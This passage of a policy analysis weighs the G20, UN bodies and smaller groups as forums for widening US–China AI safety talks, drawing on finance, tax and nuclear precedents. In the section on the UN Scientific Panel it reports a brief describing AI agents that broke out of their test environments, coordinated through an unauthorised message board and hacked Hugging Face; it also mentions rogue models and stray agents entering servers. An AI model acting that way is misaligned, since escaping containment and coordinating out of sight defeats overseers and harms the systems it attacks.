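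That statement is somewhat more open to regulation than the advance reports suggested. Ministers accept "sector-specific, risk-based approaches" and acknowledge the 2019 principles, so the statement keeps the safety language from Osaka by reference. Its six chapters cover innovation policy, public services, workers' skills, intellectual property, standards and supply chains, but none deals with dangerous capabilities, incidents or loss of control. In the chapter on standards, ministers affirm that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Consumers can judge whether a model writes good emails, but not whether it would help someone attack a hospital network. A third text from Chapel Hill, the AI Prosperity Objectives of the G20 (2026), consists of nine voluntary aims on training and skills.

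Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, an American-owned frontier developer, called on the G20 officials to set up safety tests for AI systems. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, told Bloomberg afterwards that governments should prepare together for risks such as the recent attacks by rogue models, but that agreement among so many countries was not easy. None of the ministers' three texts included a plan for joint safety tests.

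Chapel Hill therefore shows that Washington and Beijing will sign the same G20 document when it requires almost nothing of them. China gave up very little, because the ministers told every member to make its own policies and "preserve national sovereignty". The same sentence allows for "engagement in international discussions", and the principles encourage voluntary exchanges of good practice. Officials could cite those words to propose that the G20 discuss testing methods, or cite the line on sovereignty to oppose a common rule.

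The meeting may have been more useful for its side conversations. Kratsios met China's science and technology minister, Yin Hejun, and Lutnick said US and Chinese officials had discussed how they could work together. Three weeks later the two governments held their first AI exchange. Nothing public connects the two events, but G20 meetings do give ministers a reason to be in the same place.

### Atlanta and the empty South African chair

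The G20's foreign ministers met in Atlanta on 30 and 31 October 2026 and failed to agree on a joint text. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio instead issued a chair's statement that listed priorities such as energy, food and freedom of navigation, but no agreements. The Los Angeles Times' *G-20 foreign ministers end Atlanta meeting without consensus on key issues* (2026) attributes the lack of consensus to disputes over Russia's war in Ukraine, the US-Israeli war against Iran, American tariffs and China's conduct in the South China Sea. Rubio cancelled the group photograph because European ministers would not pose with Russia's foreign minister. Diplomats told the newspaper that a chair's statement had long been the plan.

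AI did not cause the failure in Atlanta, so that meeting is poor evidence about whether the G20 can agree on AI. It does suggest a risk in putting AI in a general declaration. If leaders in Miami cannot agree on Ukraine, a chair's statement may replace the whole declaration, including a paragraph on AI that nobody opposed. A separate text like the one from Chapel Hill avoids much of this risk. Human control of military AI would be harder to put in a separate text, because foreign ministers would probably discuss it alongside the wars they disagree about.

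Vocabulary may also cause trouble. After Rubio's side meeting with his Australian, Indian and Japanese counterparts, their joint statement used the term "Super Intelligence" six times, each with an asterisk. A footnote explained that the term means artificial intelligence in the other three countries. That solved the problem for four friendly governments, but the confusion would matter more in a text about safety. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people, so a promise to keep superintelligence under control would not obviously cover today's AI agents.

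South Africa was absent from these meetings because the United States had not invited it. Trump accuses its government of persecuting white South Africans, which Pretoria denies. Other members objected to the exclusion, according to the Los Angeles Times. The G20 has no charter that would let members expel a state, and no court or secretariat that could make a host admit one. Indonesia used its power as host differently in 2022, when it kept Russia on the list despite calls from Western governments to exclude it after the invasion of Ukraine.

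South Africa's absence also explains why the Chapel Hill texts use the odd phrase "who assembled in Chapel Hill" to describe the G20 ministers. Lutnick claimed that every member endorsed the texts, but that can be true only of the members who were there. South Africa trains no frontier models, so its absence does not make an accident more likely. But a stray agent could enter servers there, and South African police might have to arrest someone misusing a model. A text adopted without South Africa gives its government little reason to help. Beijing will also have noticed that a host can leave out a member it dislikes. That may be one reason China speaks of "equal participation" and prefers the UN, where no annual host controls the membership.

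The same power lets a host invite useful states. The guests in Asheville were the Netherlands, Poland, Qatar, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Three of them (the Netherlands, Singapore and the Emirates) matter for chips or data centres. A presidency that wanted to discuss the AI supply chain could invite them again without changing any rule. Beijing's objections would still keep Taiwan out.

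### How the G20 has obtained results in finance and tax

The G20 has achieved much more in financial regulation, where it had permanent institutions to work through. In April 2009, during the worst financial crisis since the 1930s, its leaders created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) at a meeting in London. They built it from a smaller forum that the G7 had set up in 1999, which mainland China and most large emerging economies had not joined. The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories and the EU, and has a permanent secretariat in Basel. About 70 more countries and territories take part through regional groups.

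The FSB cannot make law. It agrees on standards, its members promise to put them into national rules, and officials from other members review whether they did so. In November 2011 it published a first list of 29 banks whose collapse could endanger the world economy. These banks would have to hold extra capital, and national regulators wrote the requirement into their own rules over the following years. In September 2009 G20 leaders promised to move standardised derivatives trades through clearing houses by the end of 2012, but most members missed that date.

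The banking standards worked because every large bank already had a national supervisor that could inspect its books and punish it. The FSB only had to get those supervisors to set similar requirements. Frontier developers have no comparable supervisor in the United States. An "FSB for AI" set up now would therefore have no agency to coordinate in some of its most important member countries. The Carolina Principles favour existing regulators, which makes it a little harder to argue for creating new ones.

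The tax project is the closer parallel to widening the AI talks, because it began with a limited group and then opened to more countries. Its purpose was to stop multinational companies from moving profits to countries that barely tax them. The OECD staffed it, with political backing from the G20, including China and other large economies outside the OECD.

| Date | Participants | Step |
|---|---|---|
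| September 2013 | G20 leaders | Endorse the OECD's 15-point action plan |
| October 2015 | 44 countries | Complete the first package of measures |
| Mid-2016 | 82 countries and territories | Hold the first meeting of a wider group, the Inclusive Framework |
| October 2021 | 136 of the framework's 140 members | Agree on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals |
| January 2025 | United States | Trump declares that the deal has no force there |
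| January 2026 | 147 members | Agree to exempt US-based companies from the main rules |

The countries that joined in 2016 had to accept four minimum standards written by the original group. In return, they could take part as equals in later negotiations and peer reviews. Many developing countries still complained that the large economies had made the important choices before they joined. A US–China text on AI that went to the G20 almost finished would probably draw the same complaint.

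The minimum tax also included a way to deal with countries that stayed out. Suppose a company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Under the basic rule, the company's home country collects the missing 10%, or €10 million. If the home country refuses, other countries where the company operates can collect the money instead. A government that keeps its rate low therefore saves the company little and loses revenue to other countries. Dozens of countries passed the tax into law.

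The same mechanism caused the conflict with Washington because it would have let foreign governments collect extra tax from American companies. Congress had never adopted the deal. In 2025 it considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to US companies, but dropped it after the other G7 governments agreed to exempt those companies. The wider group accepted the exemption in January 2026. The deal has not collapsed, since American companies still pay the minimum taxes that individual countries charge on profits earned within their borders, but the United States, its most powerful participant, obtained special terms by leaving.

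The AI equivalent of the backstop might be a rule that no member allows an untested frontier model onto its market. Such a rule could put pressure on a small country that hosted a careless developer, but it would be much less effective against the United States or China, whose companies make the models that everyone else wants to use. The tax case suggests that the G20 can spread a commitment to well over a hundred governments if the largest economies want it, but cannot hold the United States to it after a change of president.

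### Miami and the next two presidencies

At the Miami summit on 14–15 December 2026, the leaders are due to consider formally adopting the Carolina Principles. Adoption would give the ministers' text more political weight. NDTV Profit expects the AI discussion to cover productivity, the gap between American and European regulation, and developing countries' access to chips and computing power. A sentence on incident warnings or human control would therefore be a late addition to a declaration that the sherpas have been drafting for months. Trump and Xi could still ask for one, as American and Chinese leaders did when the G20 took up their understandings on refrigerant gases in 2013 and on commercial cyber-theft in 2015.

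Britain, which holds the G20 presidency in 2027, has a longer record on frontier AI safety than any other coming host. In November 2023 it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. It also founded AISI. More recently it has been warier of broad declarations. In February 2025 Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit's statement, which Britain said lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. The British government published the G20's Chapel Hill statement (2026) on its website within two days, which at least suggests that it does not mean to disown the statement.

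South Korea takes over the G20 presidency in 2028. In May 2024 it hosted the successor to the Bletchley summit. At that meeting, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to publish plans for handling severe risks from their models. In 2025 it chaired APEC, whose leaders, including those representing the United States and China, adopted a joint initiative on AI that dealt mostly with growth and skills. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on developers of very large models.

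None of this commits Britain or South Korea to putting AI safety on the G20 agenda, but either could restore a subject that the United States has left out by giving it to a working group. During the US presidency, the sherpas first met twelve months before the summit, and AI ministers finished their text about three months before it. If Britain follows a similar schedule, a government that wants the G20 to take up incident warnings in 2027 should find out whether the United States and China would object to a short draft, then send it to Britain by January.

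## Using the United Nations

The G20 leaves out most of the world's governments, and in 2026 its host also excluded South Africa, a member. Nearly every state belongs to the UN, where South Africa's participation doesn't depend on a host's invitation. But "taking AI to the UN" can mean anything from a two-day conference to an order that binds 193 countries, so anyone who recommends it should say which UN body they mean.

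| Route | Who starts it | Decision rule | Time | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | Any member state | Consensus, or a vote in which each state counts equally | Months | Recommendation |
| Global Dialogue | Already scheduled every year; two co-chairs choose the topics | None; the co-chairs write a summary | Two days a year | None |
| Scientific Panel | Its 40 experts | The experts agree among themselves | A yearly report, with shorter briefs in between | Evidence only |
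| Security Council | Any of its 15 members | Nine votes and no veto | Days in a crisis, months for a general rule | Can bind every member state |
| Treaty | Usually the Assembly, which opens negotiations | Negotiators settle the text and each state decides whether to join | Often five years or more | Binds the states that join |
| New agency | Usually a group of states that drafts a founding treaty | As for a treaty | Almost four years for the International Atomic Energy Agency | Whatever powers its members give it |

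The Security Council can be the fastest and most forceful of these bodies, but only if none of its five permanent members objects.

### The two Assembly resolutions of 2024

Any member state can draft a General Assembly resolution. The Assembly usually tries to adopt resolutions by consensus, but a single state can request a vote. The Assembly can also create new UN bodies and assign them work.

The United States and China each led an AI resolution in the UN General Assembly in 2024, and each backed the other's. The American resolution, adopted on 21 March, promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and called on states not to use systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The Chinese resolution, adopted on 1 July, focused on helping developing countries gain skills, infrastructure and access. Both passed by consensus, and neither covered military AI.

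The follow-up depended on the sponsors. By May 2025, China had held two seminars for over 180 participants from more than 40 countries and founded a "Group of Friends" with Zambia, according to the People's Daily article *China supports UN's central role in promoting global AI governance* (2025). A new US administration took office ten months after the American resolution and came to oppose the UN's work on AI governance.

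The 2024 resolutions are still the best precedent for asking every state to endorse something that the United States and China agree on. If the two governments jointly proposed a one-page text on warning other states about runaway agents, the General Assembly would probably adopt it. Developing countries might well ask for something in return, such as better access to computing power, which would make the text longer.

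### What resolution 79/325 created

In September 2024 world leaders agreed in the Global Digital Compact to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. On 17 January 2025 diplomats began consulting member states on the details, according to the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote, creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

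The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General publishes criteria, invites applications and recommends 40 candidates to the Assembly, which appoints them. The list must balance regions, genders and levels of technological development. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and UN employees cannot serve. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Americans and Chinese can therefore hold at most four seats between them, although most frontier developers are in the United States and China.

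The Panel's task is to assess existing research in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus shorter thematic briefs. It has no right to test models or demand data from companies, but nothing in the resolution requires governments to approve its text. By contrast, governments approve the summary of each report by the UN's climate panel line by line, which makes that panel slower and more cautious but its findings harder for governments to disown. The AI Panel can publish a finding that the United States or China dislikes, but either government can then ignore it.

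The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups take part. The president of the Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and summarise the discussion.

Military AI is outside the remit of both bodies. The resolution's preamble sets this limit, which diplomats made explicit only in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The Dialogue therefore cannot take up the understanding on human involvement in military operations that Bessent described. Governments discuss military AI separately at the UN, and Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) reports on one round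 of those talks in June 2026. The Assembly has also voted on AI in nuclear command. Civilian and military AI will be hard to separate in practice, because a model that can find flaws in a hospital's network can probably find them in an army's too.

The Assembly gave neither body its own budget. It asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and encouraged donations. Staff from his office, two UN agencies and the UN's technology office share the secretariat work for the Dialogue. They can organise a conference, but an alert hub would need people on duty at night and a technical team to judge whether a warning was credible.

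### The vote on the Panel's members

The Assembly appointed the 40 experts on 12 February 2026. It often makes such appointments without a vote, but the United States asked for one. According to the United Nations press account, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. Newsday reported that American allies in Europe voted in favour.

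The US representative objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", but her reasons concerned its purpose, not its members. She called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In her view, the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Yet six months earlier, under the same president, the United States had let the Assembly create both bodies without a vote.

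Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because it objected to an expert nominated by Russia. Its representative said the expert had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. Britain, which voted for the list, asked the new members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

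The vote did not delay the Panel, whose members' terms began the same day. The United States had only one of 193 votes and could not block the Panel, and by forcing a vote it showed how few governments agreed with it. But the majority could not compel American companies to give the Panel anything.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports that the co-chairs counted more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. By either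 count, far more countries took part than could at a G20 meeting.

The co-chairs found four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that governments weigh opportunities against risks and that countries build the capacity to use AI and do not merely receive access to it.
- Gaps in computing power, data, connectivity and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and closing them will take sustained investment.
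- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to meet.

None of the four mentions loss of control, dangerous capabilities or incident warnings. One is entirely about access and capacity, and another is partly about them. The programme was more balanced, since one of its four themes was safe, secure and trustworthy AI and another was bridging AI divides. But Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* shows that even the safety theme was partly about making national rules compatible.

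The four areas reflect what the co-chairs thought delegations agreed on, not how long anyone spoke. Severe risks did come up. At the opening, Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of "red lines" and called AI an experiment on society "without a plan, and without consent", according to the United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026). Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, told reporters that balancing risks against opportunities had been a huge issue since preparations began and that nobody could do everything in two days, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Media stakeout* (2026).

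The second meeting, in New York in May 2027, matters more for a government that wants the UN to work on runaway agents. The Geneva co-chairs only had to summarise what they heard, but resolution 79/325 requires their successors to consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". Those understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may use the same review to decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form.

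The common understandings will not be binding, but they could affect whether governments expect the UN to take up incident warnings. A state that cares about this should talk to the new co-chairs, who will choose the topics, well before May.

### The Panel's first report and its brief on agents

The Panel presented its first report on the opening day in Geneva, when its members had been in office for less than five months. According to a notice by the United Nations (2026), the report is preliminary, and there were more than 2,600 candidates for the Panel's 40 seats. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

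Annalena Baerbock, then president of the Assembly, said at the press conference that the report found governments can already take concrete steps to close the gap in AI governance, but that each step requires sustained investment in states' ability to shape, evaluate and deploy AI. This finding matters for severe risks as well as for development. A government without people who can evaluate a model cannot check a developer's safety claims, and it may not know how to respond to a warning that a stray AI agent has entered one of its servers.

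The Panel dealt with severe risks more directly in a thematic brief on AI agents in September. The brief describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The brief came two months after the incident, which is much too slow for an alert but fast for a UN body, and it gave every government the same account for free.

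The Panel may best help widen the talks by writing accounts of AI incidents. American and Chinese officials disagree about much of AI policy, and third countries have reason to distrust both. An account by 40 experts from many countries, whom neither government controls, could give officials common ground for negotiations held elsewhere. The Panel can do this only for incidents that are already public.

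### The Security Council session of 23 September 2026

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under Britain's presidency, and the United States convened another in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). South Korea planned a third for September 2025. The presidency changes every month, and the country holding it can usually arrange a meeting on a subject of its choice. France used its presidency in September 2026 to hold the Council's first session specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

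The Council can bind states only on matters of international peace and security, so France had to explain why AI belonged there. It argued that AI makes it easier to obtain dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, a European diplomat gave another reason, asking whether interacting algorithms might one day start a war. Both reasons would let the Council take up some of the US–China agenda, including military AI, which the Dialogue cannot discuss.

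Four people from outside government briefed the Council: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio for the Scientific Panel. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* also quotes him as saying that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent".

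Amodei made the most specific requests. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways of verifying what models can do, and international reporting of serious safety incidents. His company, Anthropic, would have to follow such rules, which gives his support some weight. But the rules would also apply to its competitors, so he had commercial reasons to ask for them.

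Answering for the United States, White House adviser Kratsios rejected new global governance structures and said a prosperous future "will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He wanted governments to build their own expertise and legislate for their own people. He supported international dialogue as long as it did not "drift toward global governance", a phrase that the Center on International Cooperation quotes.

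China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. He also attacked "small circles" that force countries to choose sides, and said AI should not become a "game for rich countries and rich people", according to the Hong Kong news service 經濟通. He said people should always have the final decision in military uses of AI. The emergency response mechanisms he called for are similar to what the incident channel is meant to provide. The next day, Xi and Trump met in Washington for the talks that produced the channel, which does not include any other Council members.

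Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised that Britain would make control of AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global safety standards. This goes further than what Britain has done as a host before, and officials in London now have a public commitment to meet.

The meeting was a briefing, so ministers made statements and did not negotiate a resolution. But it brought the heads of two competing frontier developers before the five permanent members on the day Australia's prime minister disclosed the Medicare breach. At an earlier debate, states were divided over the Council's role in AI governance, according to the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*.

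### What a binding Council resolution might look like

The UN Security Council has made a general rule about dangerous technology before. In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked it to act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Seven months later it unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which obliges every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. The five permanent members did much of the bargaining among themselves before the other ten members saw a full draft. Some governments complained that 15 countries were legislating for everyone. Enforcement has varied widely because the Council's committee can ask for reports and offer help but does not punish states that fall behind.

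A similar resolution on AI would suit the agenda item Bessent described in May, keeping capable models away from non-state actors. Using AI to make a biological weapon is already illegal in any state that has properly implemented resolution 1540, so a new resolution would add little unless it created new duties. For example, it could oblige governments to make developers test for biological capabilities before publishing a model's weights.

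The United States, China and Russia would each have to accept that sentence or at least abstain, and Russia might want something unrelated in exchange. The Council would therefore do little to persuade Washington or Beijing, but it could extend a bargain between them to the other 191 member states within months.

### A treaty or a new agency

A treaty can set out duties in far more detail than a Council resolution, but governments need much longer to make one. The Assembly voted in December 2019 to start work on the UN's convention on cybercrime, over the objections of the United States and the European Union, and adopted the finished text five years later. Seventy-two states, including China and Russia but not the United States, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It also needed 40 ratifications to enter into force. If an AI treaty took as long, the models in use when it was finished would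 be very different from those the negotiators had in mind at the start.

Negotiators can move faster if they leave out the states that object. In 2017 a UN conference took a few months to write a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and 122 states voted for it. No state with nuclear weapons has joined. The United States and China could likewise stay out of an AI treaty written without them, although it might still affect American and Chinese companies that sell their models in the countries that joined.

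France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the Council that the world must regulate AI as it once did the atom. Such comparisons often lead to proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA grew out of President Dwight Eisenhower's speech to the Assembly in December 1953, seven years after the first attempt to begin nuclear control at the UN. It was established in July 1957, once enough states had ratified its statute. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

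The IAEA's inspectors mostly check material they can count. A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and the inspectors weigh it, take samples, attach seals and install cameras. If the amounts do not match, the agency can report the state to the Security Council. AI chips can also be counted, and large data centres are hard to hide. But a trained model is a file that someone can copy in hours. To learn whether a data centre is training a dangerous model, an inspector would need to know a lot about what the company is doing there.

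The nuclear agency also inspects least in the states with the most weapons. States that have renounced nuclear weapons must open all their nuclear material to inspection, while the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France let inspectors into only the civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China most closely, because most frontier developers are there.

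Copying the IAEA's work on accidents would be easier. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public for two days while radioactive dust crossed its borders. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires a government to notify the agency and any countries that may be affected when an accident could spread radiation abroad. They could act this quickly because the agency already existed, with staff, technical experts and both superpowers as members.

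AI has no equivalent agency. Governments that want a shared alert hub could ask an existing agency to run it, such as the International Telecommunication Union, which already helps with the Global Dialogue. That would be quicker than founding a new organisation, but members would still have to pay for the staff and agree on what counts as an incident.

### The American objection to central control

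Kratsios has made the US case against UN governance several times. In February 2026 he said AI cannot bring a brighter future if it is subject to "bureaucracies and centralised control", as Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reports. In September he said elected representatives should write the rules for their own people. Trump told the Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI.

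The objection is mostly wrong about the bodies that exist now, since none of them can impose rules on the United States without its consent. Kratsios also told the Council that international cooperation should focus on sharing best practices. That is one of the stated purposes of the Dialogue, which his government had called an overreach in February.

His worry about drift is more serious. A non-binding text can become the starting point for later rules, and the "common understandings" due in 2027 could be used that way. The cybercrime convention shows how this happens. Washington first opposed the negotiations, then took part, and many other states signed the resulting treaty without it. American companies that work abroad may have to follow such rules whatever Congress thinks of them.

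His doubts about the UN's competence are also reasonable. The UN has no specialists to match those at Britain's AI Security Institute, and a regulator without them would either accept whatever companies told it or block models at random. This is a good reason not to let the UN license models, but it has little bearing on whether a UN office could pass a warning from one government to another.

The argument that each democracy should set its own AI rules is weakest where harm crosses borders. Australians do not elect the Congress that decides what OpenAI must report, and Australia's parliament cannot easily control what an American company tests in the United States. A duty to warn the affected government would leave Congress free to write almost any other rule.

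### An equal voice for developing countries

AI came up in 128 speeches at the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. Many speakers wanted a say in the rules. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries should not merely receive standards that "they did not adequately participate in shaping", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warned that bad governance could leave developing countries dependent on technologies and rules from elsewhere. Guterres supports an equal voice for them on both AI and climate change.

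They have good reason for this. Their hospitals and banks run on computers that an uncontrolled AI agent could break into, and if an American or Chinese model helps someone start an epidemic, countries with weak health systems will probably suffer most. For many of them, the potential benefits of AI also outweigh the risks. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years under the right conditions. Their governments therefore have reason to resist a safety rule that keeps the best models in rich countries.

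The UN gives countries an equal voice in some of its bodies but not in others. In the General Assembly, Belize's vote counts as much as China's, though it gives Belize no influence over how OpenAI or Z.ai trains its next model. The rules for choosing the Panel guarantee a spread of regions and levels of development. In the Security Council, the Democratic Republic of the Congo has a two-year seat without a veto, and no country in Africa or Latin America has a permanent seat.

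Delegations in Geneva agreed mostly on capacity, access and rights, which suggests what developing countries would pursue with a larger say. Countries that cannot evaluate a model or trace an intrusion have little to contribute to talks on either, so building capacity is relevant even to someone mainly concerned about runaway agents, who may see it as a distraction. Washington and Beijing are more likely to get support for a safety text in the Assembly if they also offer help with evaluating models and tracing intrusions.

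An equal voice also makes more sense for some subjects than others. All 193 governments could reasonably help decide who receives an incident warning, how soon, and what it must contain, because any of them might need one. An equal voice is harder to justify in the exchange on testing methods, where secrecy matters more. The Assembly could settle the rules for warnings while the United States and China kept their testing talks closed, as long as other governments did not have to accept any standard from those talks without seeing it first.

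## Choosing between the G20, the United Nations and smaller groups

Officials who want to widen the US–China talks can use the G20, the UN or a smaller group, meaning any other forum of more than two states, such as the network of government institutes that test AI models. The table compares these options with the present two-state talks. Depth is how far an agreement makes its parties act differently than they would have without it, regardless of how many sign.

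| Criterion | US–China talks | G20 | United Nations | Smaller groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the states that matter | Most frontier developers, few of the possible victims | Most large economies, but not Taiwan, Singapore or the Emirates | 193 states, but not Taiwan | Whoever the founders invite |
| Legitimacy | Low among other states | Moderate, and lower since the US left out South Africa | High | Low among those left out |
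| Speed | Weeks, if both leaders want it | About a year | Months for a resolution, years for a treaty | Weeks or months once the group exists |
| Depth | Potentially high, little so far | Low on AI, higher on finance and tax | Low in the Assembly, potentially high in the Security Council | High for joint technical work, low for summit declarations |
| Secrecy | High | Low | Very low | High if the members trust each other |
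| Control of the agenda | The two governments | The presidency | Sponsors of resolutions, co-chairs and Council members | The founders or the host |
| Continuity from year to year | Depends on two leaders | Low | High for the institutions, lower for members' positions | High only with permanent staff |
| Follow-up | None announced | Other organisations do it | Reports and reviews, but no checks on developers | Joint tests in some groups, nothing in others |

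No forum ranks first in every row, and adding up the rows would not show which forum is best, because the importance of each row depends on the subject. Coverage and follow-up matter most for incident alerts, while secrecy and depth matter more for an exchange of testing methods.

### Ratings open to dispute

The UN's advantage in coverage shrinks when talks are about limiting the pace of development, because Taiwan is in neither the UN nor the G20. A smaller group could admit Taiwan, but Beijing would then usually stay away. APEC is an exception, with members including the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan (under the name Chinese Taipei). It is one of the few forums where officials from all five can meet, although its commitments are voluntary and mostly economic, and the Netherlands is not a member.

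The UN deserves its higher rating on legitimacy if legitimacy depends on whether governments had a say. Some people care more about whether a forum can deliver results, and on this point the G20's supporters can cite its members' share of the world economy. The South African case weakens their argument because it left a member without a say or a result.

The UN's reputation for slowness is also only partly deserved. It takes years to write detailed obligations, which the G20 does not attempt. If a government has a short text and has missed the start of a G20 presidency, it could well get the text through the General Assembly sooner than through the G20.

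An agreement's depth, meaning how much it changes behavior, is different from its legal force, though the two are often confused. A voluntary banking standard may change more than a binding Security Council resolution that nobody enforces, if officials from other countries review how the standard is applied. On AI, neither the G20 nor the General Assembly has yet agreed on anything that would make a frontier developer change a training run.

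The G20 may struggle to keep secrets because its 21 delegations employ many people. Two of those people anonymously described the sherpas' June drafting session to a journalist. That leak did little harm because it concerned a draft declaration. A leaked description of how an unreleased model can break into a hospital network would be much more harmful.

The UN's institutions provide continuity, but they do not stop members from changing their policies. An item can return to the General Assembly's agenda every year, and an important government may still change sides between sessions.

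### The arguments for few and for many

Economists and political scientists have long doubted that large groups can cooperate. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gave the classic reason, that each member of a large group is tempted to leave the work to others because one member's contribution makes little difference. Adding states to a negotiation also brings more objections to the text.

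In *Minilateralism* (2009), Moisés Naím, a Venezuelan writer and former trade minister, proposed inviting the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a given problem. He put the number at around 20 for trade and climate change. He accepted that the countries left out would object, but thought a deal among the important ones was better than another failed conference of nearly 200.

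Under his rule, the number of states needed varies across the AI agenda. An agreement on releasing open-weight models would need two, a lasting limit on computing power would need perhaps half a dozen, and incident alerts would need more than a small group.

Miles Kahler, an American political scientist, had already questioned the choice between small and large groups in *Multilateralism with Small and Large Numbers* (1992). He argued that large institutions after 1945 had worked better than the theory predicted, partly because the leading powers within them did much of the bargaining among themselves. In early trade rounds, for example, the main exporter and the main importer of a product would agree on a tariff, which then applied to all members. Large conferences can also simplify their negotiations. At the UN conference on the law of the sea, which about 150 states attended in the 1970s,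 committee chairs wrote single drafts so that delegates did not have to negotiate over dozens of rival ones.

On Kahler's account, Washington and Beijing could settle the core of a text in their own talks and then use the UN to extend it, so they would not have to choose between the two. But smaller states accepted the trade bargains partly in return for lower tariffs, and they would also expect something for accepting a US–China text on AI.

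In 2012, Robyn Eckersley objected to choosing members of climate talks only for their power. She proposed a small council within the UN negotiations that would combine the most capable, most responsible and most vulnerable states. A similar council for AI might include the United States, China and a few countries whose hospitals and power grids would be easy for a stray AI agent to enter. Those vulnerable countries would be harder to pick than low-lying islands in climate talks, since nearly every state could claim to be vulnerable to AI.

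### Whether to put AI under one institution

The number of institutions is a separate question from the number of members. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to ask whether a single global body should oversee AI. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is near the centralised end because most of its rules come under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while the environment is near the decentralised end.

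In their account, a central body has two clear advantages. The first is that it has more power over states and rival organisations. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. Scattered environmental agreements, by contrast, have worked against each other. The ozone treaty encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes, which strongly warm the climate, and governments took decades to correct this. The second advantage is that a central body costs less to take part in. A poor country can't send experts to a dozen meetings, and every separate organisation has to hire its own machine-learning specialists.

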